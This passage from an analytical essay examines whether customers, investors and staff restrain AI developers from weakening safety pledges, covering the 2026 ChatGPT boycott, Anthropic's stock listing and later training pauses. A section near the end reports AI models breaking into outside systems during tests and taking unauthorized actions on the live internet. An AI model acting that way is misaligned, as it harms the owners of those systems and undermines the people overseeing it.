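ChatGPT kept growing worldwide. It reached a billion monthly app users in May, when Claude had about 56 million. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users by early November, 200 million more than two months before, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). This implies that weekly users grew only from 900 million to about a billion between February and September. But OpenAI had already missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, so the slowdown began before the boycott. The weekly count may include some people more than once,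 since one person can have several accounts or devices, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

The number of paying users grew faster. OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users in February, and in December it reported a total of more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI missed some of its revenue targets, but the reports attributed this more to slow growth and competition than to the Pentagon contract. A company can also miss an ambitious target while its sales rise quickly.

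Anthropic's revenue rose much faster still. Fortune reported in November that it was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that growth had slowed in that quarter.

### Advertising, coding and the refusal

Claude was climbing the App Store rankings before the dispute became public, from 124th on January 28 to 42nd just before the Super Bowl on February 8, when Anthropic ran advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Altman called them funny but "clearly dishonest", according to Fortune (2026), which gave them more publicity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude then stayed in the top ten. However, Sensor Tower's data put it more than 20 places below first on February 22, which would mean the advertisements' effect had largely worn off.

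An advertisement from three weeks earlier does not explain why Claude's downloads doubled on February 27 and 28. Friday's jump mostly came before OpenAI announced its deal, so it was probably a response to Anthropic's refusal. Part of it was curiosity about AI in general, because ChatGPT's downloads also rose 14% that day. Anger at OpenAI over the deal can explain only what happened after the announcement, including Saturday's ChatGPT uninstalls.

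The advertisements may still have made the boycott larger. Millions of people had learned from them that Claude existed and that Anthropic disapproved of OpenAI. Anthropic had also released a tool for importing what another chatbot remembered about a user, which removed one of the main inconveniences of switching.

The longer trend is due more to Anthropic's products. Axios noted at the time that Claude was already doing very well with businesses after several launches. Card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) show that the number of Americans paying for Claude rose about 75% between January and mid-May, with gains continuing after the March spike. The data include payments by programmers who use Claude through its developer interface. In June, demand for Claude courses at the education company DataCamp was 18 times what it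 had been a month earlier, which is hard to attribute to a contract signed in February.

Anthropic's revenue is even less likely to reflect the boycott. The company would have needed 260 million new subscribers at $20 a month to earn an extra $15.6 billion in a quarter. Most of the increase must have come from businesses and programmers, who choose a model mainly for how well it works.

### What the boycott cost OpenAI

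OpenAI has not published how many subscribers it lost, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The assumptions here are that OpenAI had 50 million individual subscribers paying $20 a month each, that a third of them were American, and that those who left stayed away for a year.

| Assumption about who left | Subscribers lost | Revenue lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| QuitGPT had 2.5 million participants, who were as likely to pay as other users, and every payer cancelled | 139,000 | $33 million |
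| OpenAI lost 2% of its American subscribers, matching the fall in daily users after the first weekend | 333,000 | $80 million |
| OpenAI lost enough subscribers to equal the contract's maximum value | 833,000 | $200 million |
| OpenAI lost 13% of its American subscribers, matching the fall in daily app users from January to April | 2.2 million | $520 million |

The first estimate is probably too low, because people who protest about AI companies are more likely than average to pay for a chatbot. The last is almost certainly too high, because it includes the effects of everything else that happened to ChatGPT in the United States over three months, including Claude's improvement and the arrival of advertising in ChatGPT. It also assumes that subscribers were as likely to leave as occasional users of the free version.

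The loss would reach the full $200 million only if the boycott caused nearly 40% of that three-month decline. That is possible, but a loss of around $100 million seems more likely. This is under 1% of the $12 billion a year that 50 million subscribers would pay at this price. If half of those who left came back after three months, the loss would fall to a little over $60 million.

The contract may not have been worth $200 million to OpenAI either, because that is the most the Pentagon could spend and OpenAI has to pay for computing and engineers out of it. But OpenAI also gained a good relationship with the government, which could lead to much larger contracts, and avoided the treatment that Anthropic received. Together, these benefits may well have mattered more to OpenAI than either the contract's revenue or the subscriptions.

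The estimate leaves out staff, whose anger could cost OpenAI more than subscribers' anger. Altman called an all-staff meeting for the day after he announced the new terms.

### What users were punishing

OpenAI's users were reacting to the Pentagon contract itself rather than to a weakened pledge. OpenAI did not weaken any published limit in February 2026, and when it had deleted its ban on military work two years earlier, no boycott followed. This fits Snyder and Borghard's view that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether it is consistent with earlier commitments.

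Altman had broken faith in a smaller way, by supporting Anthropic and then taking its place within about a day. Some of the anger was about this, so the boycott probably included some audience cost. Military work alone does not seem to have been enough to provoke a boycott on this scale, since Google's customers did not organize one over the company's classified agreement in April. OpenAI had also stepped in just as the government was punishing a competitor for refusing, and Altman addressed this in his apology.

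Anthropic's experience the same week is even more discouraging for anyone relying on customers to defend safety pledges. It had just dropped its old pause commitment, yet it gained users faster than ever. Perhaps some people avoided Claude because of this, but too few to show up in the figures. Most new users had probably not heard about the change. The refusal was a much simpler story, with a clear opponent and a deadline, and it took up news coverage that might otherwise have gone to the policy. The rewritten policy may turn out to matter more to people's safety than the refusal.

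The effect of reputation also depends on whom a pledge protects. Karpoff and colleagues found that companies lose their reputation mainly when they harm people they do business with. Mass surveillance of Americans would directly harm ChatGPT's American users, while a pause commitment mostly protects people in general. OpenAI's amendment fits this pattern. It tightened the terms on surveillance, where OpenAI's customers were at risk, but did not change the clause on autonomous weapons, whose victims would mostly be foreigners.

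The amendment is also the best evidence in this episode that public pressure can move a developer. Within three days of signing, OpenAI went back to the Pentagon and obtained a clearer restriction. Counts of boycotts would class this as a success, since most targets concede nothing. But OpenAI gave up little, as it kept the contract. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute with Anthropic had never been about mass surveillance, which suggests that the department had little objection to adding it.

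Conditions were nearly ideal for a consumer boycott. The story led the news, and users had an excellent free alternative from a company that had just refused the Pentagon. A developer that quietly loosens a testing requirement will face much less public pressure.

### When the government punishes a developer for keeping its word

Anthropic kept its pledge and received the heaviest penalty of the week. It could have dropped its two limits on February 26 and remained a military supplier. Anthropic says the designation has since cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation ahead of its stock market listing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Because Anthropic is suing over the loss, it has a reason to estimate it high. But even $200 million, a tenth of $2 billion, would be about twice what the boycott probably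 cost OpenAI.

Users will punish a developer in this position for giving way, and the government will punish it for refusing. Users are numerous but slow to act together, and most of those who were angry in March had calmed down by May. The government is a single customer that can also issue orders, and it was still defending its ban in court seven months later. When avoiding government punishment raises G, the gain from dropping a pledge, to billions of dollars, an expected loss of $100 million in subscriptions will not make the developer keep the pledge.

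How much a government can add to G depends partly on the courts. Lin's ruling limits the government to refusing to buy, as any customer may. If the Washington decision survives, the Pentagon can also treat a developer's restrictions on its own product as a security threat. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warned that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Other developers can draw conclusions before the case ends, because even a company that wins after several months has lost the business for those months.

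Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its revenue came from elsewhere and was growing very quickly. Even so, its filing for the stock market listing names the Pentagon dispute among the risks to investors, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A smaller developer that relied on government contracts would have had far less other revenue to make up for the loss.

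## What investors and staff did after pledges were weakened

Investors and employees are far fewer than customers, but each one can do a developer more harm. Their reactions are also easier to look for, because share prices are public and people who resign in protest often say why.

### How to read a share price

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Researchers use several months of ordinary trading to work out how the company's shares usually move with the market. They then subtract the movement they would have expected on the day of the news:

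abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

The abnormal return is R − (a + bM), where R is the company's return that day, M is the market's, and a and b are constants estimated from earlier trading. Suppose a listed company called Corvane has an a of zero and a b of 1.2. If the market falls 2%, Corvane's shares should fall 2.4%. If they fall 3.4% on the day it drops a pledge, the abnormal return is −1%. Researchers then check whether Corvane often has abnormal returns like that on days without any news.

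A change in share price can measure investors' reaction to news only if they learned the news at a known time, had not expected it, and learned nothing else important at the same time. The fall in Alphabet's shares in February 2025 does not meet the last condition. Google replaced its AI Principles on February 4, and Alphabet published its quarterly results after trading closed that day, so investors had both pieces of news before the shares fell on February 5. The results showed slower growth in cloud computing, and Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion on equipment in a year, more than analysts had expected. One day's price cannot show how much of the fall was due to the principles, and the results could easily explain all of it.

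Even on a day with less other news, Alphabet's share price would have revealed little about how investors reacted. The company was worth about $2.5 trillion, so an ordinary daily move of 1.5% changed its value by nearly $40 billion. Investors would have had to value the old promise at tens of billions of dollars for the effect of its removal to stand out.

A share price also combines the cost of dropping a pledge with the gain. Once everyone knows about the change, the company's value should move by about G − L/(r + d), in the terms used earlier. If Corvane gains $200 million and loses business worth $300 million, its value falls by $100 million, a third of the damage to its reputation. If the gain were also $300 million, the price would not move.

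### Anthropic's stock market debut

Anthropic was still private when it replaced its pause commitment in February 2026, so it had no public share price to show how investors reacted. Traders later bet on its value in prediction markets, and Mowshowitz notes that they lowered their valuation by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue. If anyone was trading seriously in late February, similar prices from then would allow a rough event study of the change to the commitment.

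Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share and passing the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale then used their option to buy more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price.

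Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. They opened at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Anthropic's value |
|---|---|---|
| February | Raises $30 billion | $380 billion |
| February 24 | Replaces its pause commitment | No new price |
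| May 28 | Raises $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 18 | Sets the offering price at $83 | About $1.1 trillion |
| November 19, opening | First trade at $111.50 | About $1.5 trillion |
| November 19, close | Last trade at $97.17 | $1.3 trillion |

The February figures come from a blog post, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The closing value comes from *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026). The other two November values are the earlier share prices multiplied by the same number of shares.

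Anthropic's share price on its first day of trading does not show whether investors approved of its safety policy. The shares closed above the offering price, but banks often set that price below what the market will pay. Investors who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close, but *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite also fell 2.3% that day and that American indexes reached seven-month lows. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that people had once expected a valuation of $2 trillion, but that Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before and opponents of data centers were about to take control of Congress.

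### Warnings before the sale

On November 18, the day before trading began, about 90 people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They argued that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". They also accused the company of lobbying for regulation that served its own interests, and concluded that it was "not a safe AI company".

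The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). In its announcement, the center mentioned that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Some signatories want AI development to stop and others, such as Guillaume Verdon, want it to go as fast as possible, so they probably did not all object to the same thing.

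"Quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic did announce the February rewrite, though without mentioning pausing.

The statement was aimed largely at investors and employees, but few signatories were either. None listed Anthropic as an employer, and only a couple ran investment funds. Several had founded other AI companies, which gave them a commercial reason to dislike Anthropic.

Amodei addressed the broader worry the next morning, before he rang the opening bell. He promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its models were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). This spoken promise goes further than the company's written ones, which mostly depend on what competitors do. Mowshowitz took the prospectus, the document describing the company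 to investors, to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

Officials in five states led by Democrats had also pressed Anthropic to be more open and to explain how it could warn of catastrophe and still sell shares, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026). In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, had urged the company to postpone the sale until it resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*.

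Levine's request was the closest thing to investor pressure, because he oversees public pension funds. Anthropic opened talks with him within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). The company went ahead with the sale five weeks later. His concerns were also much broader than a change to one policy.

### Whether investors cared

By November, Anthropic's rewrite had been public for almost nine months, so the MisAnthropic Statement contained little about it that investors could not already have known. If they thought the change had damaged the company, they would have allowed for this when deciding what to pay for the shares. The price would have looked much the same if they didn't care, so the first day of trading does not show which was the case.

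The private sale in May is slightly more informative because it came three months after the rewrite. Investors who put in $65 billion presumably knew about such a prominent change, and they valued Anthropic at two and a half times February's figure. But its revenue was growing so fast that outsiders could not have detected a moderate penalty for the rewrite, such as a 5% reduction in the valuation, or about $50 billion.

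Investors may also have welcomed the change. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old policy could have stopped Anthropic from training new models for years. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Investors who bought shares because of that plan would have seen the old promise as a risk if they took it seriously, and those who thought Anthropic would never keep it had no reason to react when it was weakened. These explanations seem more likely than a hidden penalty, though share prices alone cannot prove it.

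Anthropic's warnings may also reduce the market's reaction to future bad news. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed that type of risk. Anthropic disclosed many risks, and its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

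### Reputation in the prospectus

In a prominent warning to investors, Anthropic said that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, Nolan reports. Customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic was warning that it could lose business by keeping a pledge, rather than by weakening one.

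In an amendment on November 2, Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, defined as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains that this could trigger extra safety rules. Investors therefore had notice that the policy could soon affect the business. If Anthropic changes the definition again, they will have an unusually clear record to compare the new version with.

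Mowshowitz thought the company played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal business. A developer can lose credibility with safety researchers this way, but promising large sacrifices can worry investors.

Selling shares to the public creates legal liability for what the company tells investors. The State of AI contrasts Anthropic's earlier warnings about extinction, which helped it stand out from competitors, with the same warnings in a prospectus, where what it writes can have legal consequences. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in its registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. To sue over other statements, such as Amodei's speech, they would generally have to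 prove intent or recklessness under the rules against fraud.

But these laws require a company's statements to be accurate and do not require it to keep its safety policy. Investors may have a case if Corvane tells them it tests every model when it does not, but probably not if it describes its policy accurately and weakens it a year later. They must also have lost money, so they would have nothing to recover if weakening the pledge raised profits and the share price, however dangerous the change was for everyone else.

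American securities law also requires companies to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, so they may not have to disclose risks of harm to other people. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of incidents that damaged society, such as by harming democratic processes. A pause commitment mainly protects people outside the company, so investors' lawsuits are a poor way to enforce it.

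### Why people resigned

Several people have left AI companies over military work or broken promises, including Liguori and Turner at Google DeepMind. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's Pentagon agreement. She argued that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation.

Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported on February 16 that safety researchers had publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within the past week. They could not have been reacting to the public announcements of Anthropic's new policy or OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which came later that month. Anthropic staff could have known about the new policy in advance, though, since Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for a year.

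In September, an Anthropic researcher quit and warned that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Coxon, apparently the same researcher, had joined earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. The State of AI reports that he considered its safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors moved ahead. He objected to the race between companies, which would have worried him even if Anthropic had never promised to pause. His decision to join also suggests that the company could still attract people with its reputation in the year it dropped that promise.

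People who resign have reasons to describe their motives generously, so it helps to look at what they gave up. Startups commonly give employees shares in stages, starting after their first year. If Anthropic did this, someone who joined in 2026 and quit that September left without any shares, two months before the company went public. A person mainly interested in money would have stayed. An employee with several years of shares would lose much less money by leaving, especially for a better-paid job at a competitor, so an ethical explanation from that person would be weaker evidence.

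NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion in shares, an average of almost $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who have more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. This wealth could make it easier to resign on principle, but employees who keep their shares lose money if a safety decision lowers the price. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that such stakes could influence how staff approach safety decisions.

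### Letters and movement between companies

Employees can protest without leaving. In late February 2026, several hundred people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic had. Neither this letter nor the later one at Google prevented a contract, though pressure from staff as well as customers may have contributed to OpenAI's tighter surveillance terms.

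The letters were also mainly about military uses of AI, so they are weak evidence that employees punish a company for changing a safety policy.

Data on job changes could reveal staff who protested by quietly leaving. The 2025 *State of Talent Report* from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. The report also put Anthropic's retention rate at 80%, compared with 67% at OpenAI. These figures fit the idea that people prefer to work for a company with a strong safety reputation. But Anthropic was also smaller and growing quickly, so it had fewer people to lose and more jobs to offer, and its shares were rising in value.

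SignalFire's figures also predate the decisions of February 2026, so they cannot show whether anyone changed jobs because of those decisions. A better test would compare departure rates for Anthropic's safety researchers and its other technical staff before and after the rewrite. Both groups benefited from the rising share price, but the safety researchers were more likely to have joined because of the policy. If departures rose sharply after February among the safety researchers but not among the other staff, the rewrite would be a plausible cause. Anyone running the test would also need to know how much unvested stock people gave up and where they went next.

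### Which group has more power

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The shares that Google, Nvidia and the other corporate buyers received in November generally carry no vote.

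Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to provide more money. Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and the public and private share sales brought it less than $118 billion. Most of the rest will have to come from customers, but the company would find it much harder to grow if investors lost confidence. Investors therefore have considerable power over its plans, but little reason to use that power to defend a pause commitment. Tallarita expects private investors to press the company when a safety decision hurts profits. Several of the companies that bought shares in November also make chips, and they would sell fewer chips if Anthropic stopped training models.

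Employees have more leverage here because the company needs their work every day. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $3.2 million per employee. If 1% of staff left and revenue fell in proportion, Anthropic would lose about $170 million a quarter, more than the ChatGPT boycott probably cost OpenAI in a year. The real loss could be much smaller if the company replaced them easily, or much larger if they included the people who knew how to train its next model.

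Anthropic's employees also have a formal role through a special class of shares, which can vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and NPR's legal experts worried that they might do this in a dispute over safety. Employees could therefore help defend a pledge or help remove the Trust, which is supposed to watch over it.

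So far, employees have seldom used this power successfully to defend a pledge. Google's staff won a new pledge in 2018 after the protest over Project Maven, but far fewer signed in 2026, and the company went ahead. Only a tiny fraction of Anthropic's staff are known to have resigned, and none of them is known to have given the February rewrite as the main reason. Investors have done even less. The strongest request from anyone responsible for investors' money led to talks, which were followed by the largest share sale in history.

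## Cases in which a developer gave way or held back

Staff and investors have seldom defended a pledge successfully, but developers have sometimes reversed a decision after criticism, or slowed down when they could have gone ahead. These cases are the best evidence that reputation restrains developers, though other factors, such as the law, a government, or worry about what a model could do, may also have influenced each decision.

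### OpenAI frees its former staff to criticize it

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused, believing he would lose most of his family's wealth.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Less than a week after the first article, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clause, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

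OpenAI had made no public pledge about how it would treat people who left, so the damage was a reputational cost and not an audience cost. Publicity is a more likely reason than the law for OpenAI's backing down, especially as two leaders of its safety research had just resigned and one had accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. Engineers deciding where to work would have seen news of both the resignations and the company's treatment of departing staff. The law may have played some part, because American securities rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting violations to the regulator, and whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements on those grounds. But their complaint became public in July, after OpenAI had backed down.

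OpenAI gave up little by abandoning the clause, which it said it had never used. The concession still matters for pledges, because former employees are often the first to notice when a pledge is weakened and can explain what the change means. Steven Adler, for example, left OpenAI after it abandoned the clause, and in 2025 he criticized the company for dropping a testing requirement without saying so.

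### OpenAI keeps its nonprofit in control

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and from 2019 the nonprofit controlled the company that built and sold its models. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit with shares in the business.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a competitor, was already suing the company. In April 2025 former employees and several Nobel laureates signed an open letter against OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control, and dozens of California charities petitioned the state's attorney general. On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

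Those two attorneys general supervise charities' assets and could have gone to court to stop the plan, a power that no customer or employee has. Because outsiders could enforce the arrangement, it was more than a pledge in the sense used here. The campaigners understood this and aimed much of their effort at the attorneys general. Public opinion probably mattered mainly because it gave the two elected officials a reason to use their authority.

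OpenAI also kept much of what it wanted. It removed the cap on investors' profits, and SoftBank, which could have cut its investment by billions of dollars if the restructuring failed, went ahead with the investment. The attorneys general let the new structure proceed in October 2025. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. Public pressure helped formally entrench these terms, because OpenAI must now deal with two states before it changes them.

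### The commitments that left Anthropic's website

In early March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had deleted material about its 2023 White House commitments from its transparency site. The Midas Project, a small group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, had noticed the deletion. The missing material included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to study bias.

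Anthropic answered that it still stood by the commitments and that the site already described its work to meet them. It promised to add a section showing where that work matched the commitments, and the site later had a page on the company's voluntary commitments. Anthropic's response was therefore more a denial that it had weakened its pledges than a reversal.

President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI in January, so a company might have preferred not to advertise promises it had made to the previous administration. Nothing public shows that this was the motive, and someone may simply have tidied up the site. Either way, Anthropic needed only a web page to reaffirm the promises. Because one small watchdog was able to get a silent deletion into the news, the episode is better evidence that audiences notice changes than that they deter companies from making them.

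### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can make a developer reverse a decision much faster when they lose something they use every day. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. After users objected, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analyzed 61,846 posts on X from the Keep4o campaign. People wrote about the value they had built up through long use, and argued that the replacement was inadequate and OpenAI's decisions unreasonable. They had no pledge to enforce but wanted a product back, which OpenAI could supply by keeping an existing model running.

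Altman then promised plenty of notice before any future removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' warning. The promise gave campaigners little help because it did not specify a notice period. OpenAI did not relent this time, though the campaign had been running for six months. By OpenAI's count, only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

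The users also wanted something that OpenAI considered less safe in one respect. Wu notes that the company had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. Giving customers what they ask for does not necessarily lead a developer to keep its safety promises.

### Training pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. The break-in caught OpenAI officials unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the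 largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks later. It had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit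 of a narrow task.

OpenAI's pause is the better candidate for a case where a pledge worked. The company gave as a second reason that tests suggested an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had this ability. Karnofsky had warned that when a finding would be expensive to act on, a company is tempted to decide that its model falls short of the threshold. OpenAI instead treated the doubt as a reason for caution. But the break-in alone might have led it to pause, even without the framework.

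Anthropic's pause in some AI training had less to do with any promise. The company had removed its pause commitment in February. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026), it had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. Disclosing the pause was therefore slightly embarrassing.

Fear of blame could explain both pauses. Another break-in would have been far harder to excuse than the first, in the press or in court. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. But Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours,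 so staff were hardly forcing reluctant managers to act.

Anthropic also had reason to be careful because of the government. The White House had shut down its flagship models in June, according to *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026). After that experience, and while preparing to sell shares, the company would want to avoid another incident whatever its policy required.

Plain concern about danger fits the details best. Both companies had just seen their models break into other people's systems, and OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which both companies suspected of contributing to the behavior. Both also announced the pause only after it had begun. A company acting purely for show would probably have announced it at the start, though it might have kept quiet to avoid alarming investors.

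Developers sometimes keep a model unreleased for reasons other than restraint. Around the same time, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a system called Model 2, which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The company was already using Model 2 heavily for its own work. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell.

OpenAI withdrew another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns in late September. In *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, published on the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) notes that President Trump was about to give the AI race more prominence. Given that timing, the withdrawal could reflect concern about the model, compliance with the Preparedness Framework or political caution, so it is weak evidence for any one of them.

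### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back again. News reports described the decision differently. Eadicicco wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists pausing launches among Anthropic's voluntary safety practices. The most specific commitment concerned pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January".

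Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

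Nine months after removing its promise to delay a model, Anthropic delayed one. Its two remaining promises probably did not require this, because Anthropic had no clear lead and few people would say that all its competitors had contained catastrophic risk. On the lead, Amodei wrote in the same passage that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, an audience cost cannot explain the delay, since Anthropic would not have broken a promise by releasing the model on time.

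Anthropic had plenty of other reasons to delay training its latest model. A few weeks earlier, METR had reported that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, partly because AI was helping with the work, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that progress since the summer was so fast that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up.

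Critics had also been unusually active. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. The MisAnthropic Statement had appeared days earlier. But Anthropic had started moving staff to safety work months before the November protests, so the protests can't have caused the whole shift. They may still have influenced the delay, or at least the decision to announce it.

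A change of power in Washington was also approaching, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions on AI. The essay in which Amodei announced the delay also proposed a law that would require testing and limit how quickly companies can use a new model to build the next one. A company has more credibility in asking Congress for a slowdown if it has already delayed its own work.

The episode gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a developer can pause without a fixed commitment. But Anthropic chose when to delay, for how long and on what conditions the delay would end, whereas its old policy would have required it to stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate. Critics of the February rewrite worried mainly about a pause that Anthropic would not want to make.

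### What the delay cost

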